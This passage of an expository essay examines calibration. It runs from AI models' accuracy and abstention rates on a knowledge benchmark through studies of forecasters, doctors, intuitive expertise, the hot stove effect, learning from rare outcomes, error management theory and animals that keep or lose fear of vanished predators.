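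The scores have risen partly because the models know more. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so a score of 20 means it answered about 37% wrongly and abstained on only 6%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly, answered about 24% wrongly and abstained on 9%. Of the questions they didn't answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to about 86% and Claude Fable 5.1 to about 73%.

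These rates don't measure calibration directly. When Claude Fable 5.1 chose to answer, it was right about 74% of the time. If it had a 74% chance of being right on each of those questions, answering all of them was the correct choice under this scoring. If its chance was nearly 100% on some and 20% on others, it should have abstained on the others. Only a confidence for each answer could distinguish these cases.

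Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their review doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and the AA-Omniscience scores for those two models measure only their knowledge and how often they abstain.

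## Studies of people and animals

People can say how likely they think an event is, so researchers can compare those probabilities directly with what happens. The selection pressure on a person's beliefs is mostly feedback, such as a failed forecast or a bad meal, which changes what the person expects next time. Some occupations provide much more feedback than others, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether feedback keeps beliefs calibrated.

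### Weather forecasters and other experts

The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. Its forecasters give a probability on each public forecasting shift and soon learn whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, report that forecasters can give reliable (the meteorologists' word for calibrated) probabilities for both rain and temperature.

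*Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) tested four forecasters in Denver with an average of 26 years' experience. Two of them gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the day's high or the night's low, and a wider range with a 75% chance. Over 132 forecasts, the narrower ranges contained the temperature 45.5% of the time and the wider ones 73.5%. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the figure for the narrower ranges would typically differ from 50% by about 4 points by chance. The forecasts were also informative, since the central estimates of all four forecasters missed by 3.8°F on average, compared with 8.9°F for a rule that always predicts the usual temperature for the month.

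The other two forecasters did worse. They had to state the chance that the temperature would fall within a fixed range of 5°F or 9°F, and their probabilities were on average considerably too high. One of them also guessed 1.5°F too low on average, which would put more temperatures outside his ranges. With only two people in each group, we can't tell whether the format or the forecasters caused the difference, but decades of daily feedback didn't guarantee calibration on a new kind of question.

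Rare events are harder to predict, even for professional forecasters. An analysis of short-range forecasts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that inexperienced forecasters already had some skill, except in predicting events that happen very rarely or nearly always.

Experts on politics get much less feedback. Philip Tetlock collected their forecasts over many years for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain or nearly certain didn't happen.

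Forecasters who see fewer outcomes take longer to find out that they are miscalibrated. If the events that someone calls 80% likely happen 65% of the time, it takes about 40 such forecasts to distinguish the gap clearly from chance. A weather forecaster who says "80%" once a week has enough evidence within a year. An analyst who makes two such forecasts a year, each about the next decade, needs 20 years to make them and another ten to see how the last ones turn out.

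Doctors fall somewhere in between. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of a 1981 study) reports that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia but responded sensibly to differences in how informative the symptoms were. Ordinary practice may not correct the overestimation, because a doctor who treats a suspected pneumonia and sees the patient recover still doesn't know whether the patient had it.

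Training improves calibration for some medical judgments but not others. When 56 pediatricians at different stages of training predicted test results, those with more training gave better-calibrated probabilities for chest X-rays. Calibration for throat cultures did not improve consistently with training, although about 30% of both tests came back positive.

Quizzes produce larger errors, but they are a less fair test of selection. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) reports that 200 people who judged which of two American cities was larger were 75% confident on average and right 45% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the usual clues must have misled people on these questions. Some psychologists therefore insist on drawing questions at random from a natural domain, where a clue that has worked before should keep working.

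Dorst argues that miscalibration doesn't show irrationality. Suppose someone draws a coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tosses it ten times. A reasonable person gives each toss a 60% chance of heads, but either all ten tosses or none will land heads, so the forecasts will be miscalibrated. This is a good objection to calling people irrational, but the question about selection is whether their beliefs match the world, and an unlucky or misinformed person's beliefs don't. The example also shows that ten forecasts of outcomes with a shared cause, such as a single war or recession, provide much less feedback than ten independent ones.

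### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions work, such as fire commanders. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues to what is happening or about to happen, and long practice with quick, clear feedback so that the person can learn those cues.

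Intensive-care nurses meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. Interviewers later identified the cues the nurses used, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker is regular because good bets improve a player's results over time, even though many of them lose. The stock market is not regular, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, traders would already have acted on it and changed the price.

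The two conditions resemble those in the half-life formula, where an error shrinks faster if the domain comes up often and the penalty responds to the error. That formula also assumed that outcomes accurately show whether a judgment was right, and Kahneman and Klein describe a case in which they did not. A physician in the early 20th century had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. Each infection made him more confident in a worthless intuition. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked".

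Statistical feedback may also do little to change a belief. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

The same person can meet the conditions in one task and not in another. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. A fire commander has probably never seen a fire in a skyscraper whose steel supports have lost their heat shielding. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is typical of professionals. It also makes people overconfident, because they gain confidence from ample feedback on short-term judgments and carry it into long-term ones.

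Kahneman and Klein argue that people, including experts, have no reliable inner sign, including confidence, that separates a skilled intuition from a guess. But experts can often recognize an unusual situation from its outward features, which Klein considers a mark of real expertise, and people in fields with clear feedback and direct consequences seem to know their limits better. Recognizing the limits of one's skill is close to the "knows-what-it-knows" ability that calibration on past cases doesn't provide.

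When cues are weak, people learn less from experience than the cues allow. A review of 136 comparisons between clinicians and simple statistical rules found that the rules did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and neither in 65. Kahneman and Klein note that people rarely miss a strong cue in such studies. The rules do better because they detect weak cues and use them consistently. Kahneman and Klein give personal loan approval as an example of a task suited to rules, because few borrowers default and a loan officer has few defaults to learn from.

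### The hot stove effect

In each of these cases, outcomes arrived regardless of what the expert believed. When a person's beliefs determine which outcomes they see, some errors can survive even in a regular environment with immediate feedback. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this. They argue that the habit of repeating what has worked may be enough to make people and organizations appear cautious, even without a built-in dislike of risk or change.

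For example, an option might pay +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true value is 0. A learner tries it repeatedly, estimates its value as the average payment so far, and permanently stops choosing it once that average falls below zero.

Half of all learners lose on the first try and stop, believing the option is worth −1. The rest continue until their losses exceed their wins by one, which always happens eventually. A learner who stops after n tries has a total of −1 and so a final estimate of −1/n.

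| Tries before giving up | Share of learners | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1 |
| 3 | 12.5% | −0.33 |
| 5 | 6.25% | −0.20 |
| 7 | 3.9% | −0.14 |
| 9 or more | 27.3% | −0.11 or closer to 0 |

To find the average, let T be the number of tries before the learner gives up. A standard result for random walks is that the expected value of sᵀ, for any s between 0 and 1, is (1 − √(1 − s²))/s. Dividing this by s and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the expected value of 1/T, which is π/2 − 1. The mean final estimate is therefore

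1 − π/2 ≈ −0.57.

The bias comes entirely from the rule for stopping, since every payment was an unbiased sample and the learner averaged the payments correctly. A learner who is too optimistic about an option tries it again and corrects the estimate, but one who is too pessimistic stops collecting the evidence that would correct it.

The error does no harm in this example because the option's true value is zero. Suppose instead that the option gives +1 with a probability of 60%, for a true value of 0.2 per try. Forty percent of learners now give up after one try, and two thirds eventually give up. If learners made ten tries before judging, only about 17% would have a negative average at that point. The extra tries would reduce a learner's total reward if the option turned out to be bad, so a process that rewards immediate results can favour learners who give up early.

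Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory from learners who avoid an option completely to learners who merely sample it less when it seems worse. Suppose a learner tries the fair option nine more times after winning 1 and once more after losing 1. The average estimate will be 0.1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so the mean is −0.2. MuZero's training data depends on its own behaviour policy, so its errors about the actions it rarely takes should be biased in a similar way.

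### Learning traps in experiments

Russell Fazio, J. Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook tested this mechanism with a computer game in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004). Players saw beans that differed in shape and number of speckles, and had to decide which to eat. Good beans added energy and bad ones removed it, and players learned a bean's value only by eating it. Afterwards they identified bad beans more accurately than good ones, and misjudged many good beans as bad. This asymmetry disappeared when the game revealed a bean's value whether or not the player ate it, so players had misjudged good beans because they lacked evidence rather than because they couldn't learn about them.

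In *The Limits of Learning* (2018), Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis studied a trap that comes from attending to too few features. Suppose only mushrooms that are both red and spotted are poisonous. Someone who falls ill after eating one may conclude that all red mushrooms are poisonous and avoid them. This belief prevents further poisoning, so it seems to work, but the person never discovers that plain red mushrooms are safe. In experiments with this structure, people often settled on the simpler rule and kept it. Rich and Gureckis tried several changes they expected to help, but people still fell into the trap.

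Young children may be better than adults at escaping wrong conclusions drawn from bad outcomes. In *Children Are More Exploratory and Learn More Than Adults in an Approach-Avoid Task* (2022), Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik found that children kept trying options that had gone badly and were more likely than adults to discover the true rule. The drawback is that many of the options children go back to really are bad.

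### Rare outcomes learned from experience

The hot stove effect makes people too pessimistic about what they avoid. People can also be too optimistic when harm is rare, since a person may try a dangerous option many times before it hurts them.

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared two ways of learning about a gamble in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One group read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other group could press two buttons as often as they liked before making a single real choice. Each press showed them one outcome, but they didn't win or lose anything by it. The table shows three of the six problems.

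| Gamble | Certain alternative | Chose the gamble after reading | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

In each problem, people who sampled chose as if the less likely outcome mattered less. They were more willing to risk a rare loss and less interested in a rare gain. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or about seven times per button.

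About 48% of people who draw seven samples will never see an outcome that has a 10% chance of occurring. The samples are still unbiased on average, because everyone else sees the outcome in at least one of seven draws, or at least 14% of the time. If everyone who missed the large loss took the gamble, and the rest chose like the people who had read the probabilities, 67% would take it, which is close to the 72% observed. The same reasoning predicts that 25% would take the gamble with the rare gain, and 20% did.

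It works less well for the first problem. About 58% of people who draw seven samples would see at most one failure. Even if all of them took the gamble, the predicted share of people taking it would be 73%, compared with the observed 88%. Only about 25 people in each group answered each problem, so a difference of this size is suggestive at most.

Other researchers have argued over how much of the difference between reading and sampling is explained by small samples. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar reanalysed the data in 2006, replacing the true probabilities with the frequencies each person had seen, and concluded that sampling error was enough to explain it. Tim Rakow, Kali Demes and Ben Newell (2008) gave some people written descriptions of the samples others had drawn, and most of the difference disappeared.

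Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart (2009) instead removed the sampling error by making each person's samples match the true probabilities. People still gave rare outcomes too little weight when they chose, although they judged the frequencies accurately when asked. Their representation was right, but they discounted the rare outcome somewhere between representing it and choosing. This is the reverse of the mouse that wildly overestimates danger but acts correctly.

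Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest single cause, accounting for more of the effect than any flaw in how people weigh what they have seen. A difference remained after the researchers had nearly eliminated sampling error, so both sides were partly right.

### Error management

Natural selection could in principle make people wary of rare dangers they have never experienced. Error management theory, which Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, predicts that it will do so through a bias. When one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other, selection favours making the more harmful one less often, even if this means many more mistakes in total. Smoke detectors follow the same principle, because a missed fire may be fatal while a false alarm is only a nuisance.

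Haselton and Buss applied this to courtship. They argued that an ancestral man lost more by missing a woman's interest than by imagining it, and they found that men tended to overestimate women's interest. Later examples concern perception. People hear a sound that grows louder as changing more than one that fades by the same amount, and they judge a drop to be greater from the top than from the bottom. Exaggeration is the safer error in both cases, because the growing sound may come from an approaching object and a person at the top could fall.

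The usual objection is that a cautious decision rule would do just as well as a biased belief. A mouse can run from every shadow, for example, even if its estimate of the danger is exactly right. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson made this argument in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010), pointing out that unequal harms justify biased behaviour but don't prove the case for biased belief. James Marshall and colleagues (2013) argued similarly that many supposed biases are just good decisions under uncertainty. An animal with an accurate estimate can also adapt more easily if circumstances change, because it can adjust its threshold for acting without unlearning anything.

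Defenders reply that real nervous systems can't keep an exact estimate and a separate threshold for every decision. Dominic Johnson, Daniel Blumstein and colleagues argue in *The Evolution of Error* (2013) that biases are adaptive because of such limits. Some economists have made a related point about desires. Mutation can easily strengthen a sexual urge, but it would be very unlikely to produce an animal that knows that a single encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and that this chance varies with the partner's age and health.

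Suppose an animal acts on any belief it holds with more than 50% confidence, whatever the decision. Suppose also that it should flee from a certain kind of shadow, even though only 2% of those shadows are cats. If selection can change only the animal's estimate that the shadow is a cat, it will push that estimate above 50%. The inflated estimate then harms the animal wherever it uses it for something else, such as deciding whether to abandon its nest. A biased belief is therefore most likely to evolve where it serves one urgent purpose and the threshold for acting is hard to change.

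Behaviour alone can't settle the dispute, because a person or animal would flee in the same situations whether the bias was in perception or only in the response. Laboratory judgments of loudness and height are better evidence, because participants gain nothing by being cautious and the bias still appears. At least some of the bias therefore seems to be in perception itself. The evidence on courtship is weaker, because a man who reports that a woman is interested may be expressing a hope.

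### Animals whose predators have vanished

When a predator disappears from a region, its prey may keep fearing it even though the fear no longer helps them survive. Island animals show that such fear can weaken over long periods. William Cooper, Alexander Pyron and Theodore Garland (2014) compared 66 lizard species and found that those on islands let a person come closer before fleeing, and closer still on islands farther from the mainland.

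The change can be fast. In 2003, Australian conservationists moved northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, to an island without cats or dingoes. *The Perils of Paradise* (Chris Jolly, Jonathan Webb and Ben Phillips, 2018) reports that quolls from the mainland avoided the scent of both predators, and so did their captive-born offspring, which had never met either. After 13 generations on the island, quolls showed no aversion, and neither did their captive-born offspring. The difference was therefore probably inherited.

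Random mutation can't explain such a rapid loss. If mutations disabled the response in one offspring out of 1,000, only about 1.3% of quolls would have lost it after 13 generations. For selection to reduce the share of wary quolls from 95% to 5% in that time, wary quolls would need to leave about 36% fewer offspring than fearless ones. That seems a large disadvantage to come from disliking a scent that was absent from the island. Wary quolls may also have been more timid in general and so fed less, or the few animals that founded the population may have been unusually bold.

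In other cases the fear lasts. Richard Coss (1999) estimated that some populations of California ground squirrels have lived without snakes for 70,000 to 300,000 years, yet they still recognize snakes and respond to them. Tammar wallabies on Kangaroo Island, off southern Australia, have lived apart from most mammalian predators for about 9,500 years. Blumstein and colleagues (2000) reported that these wallabies became more watchful when they saw a stuffed fox or cat, but not when they heard recorded sounds of predators.

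Blumstein's explanation, the multipredator hypothesis, is that defences against different predators share parts, so any remaining predator maintains defences that also work against the missing ones. Kangaroo Island still had eagles, but tammars on Kawau Island in New Zealand, where people introduced them in the 19th century, had no important predators. Within about 130 years, the Kawau tammars had lost some of their defences, including the usual tendency to adjust their vigilance to group size.

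This is the biological version of a parameter that serves two domains, since experience with eagles can preserve a response to foxes. A defence should also be more likely to persist if it interferes little with ordinary life. Constant vigilance takes time from feeding every day, but a squirrel that would freeze at a snake loses nothing if no snake ever comes, so selection doesn't remove the response. The quolls are an exception, because their response to scent should also have been harmless when there was nothing to smell.

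On an island without predators, a fearless animal judges the danger correctly, because it is close to zero. Its judgment becomes wrong only when predators return, and whether it can learn then depends on whether it survives its first mistakes. Joel Berger, Jon Swenson and Inga-Lill Persson (2001) studied moose in places where wolves and bears were coming back after 50 to 130 years. The moose were very vulnerable at first. But mothers near Yellowstone that lost calves to wolves survived to learn from the loss and became highly sensitive to wolf howls, so behaviour adjusted within a single generation. When conservationists released quolls from the island population on the mainland, dingoes killed many of them, and a quoll rarely survives a dingo attack to learn from it.
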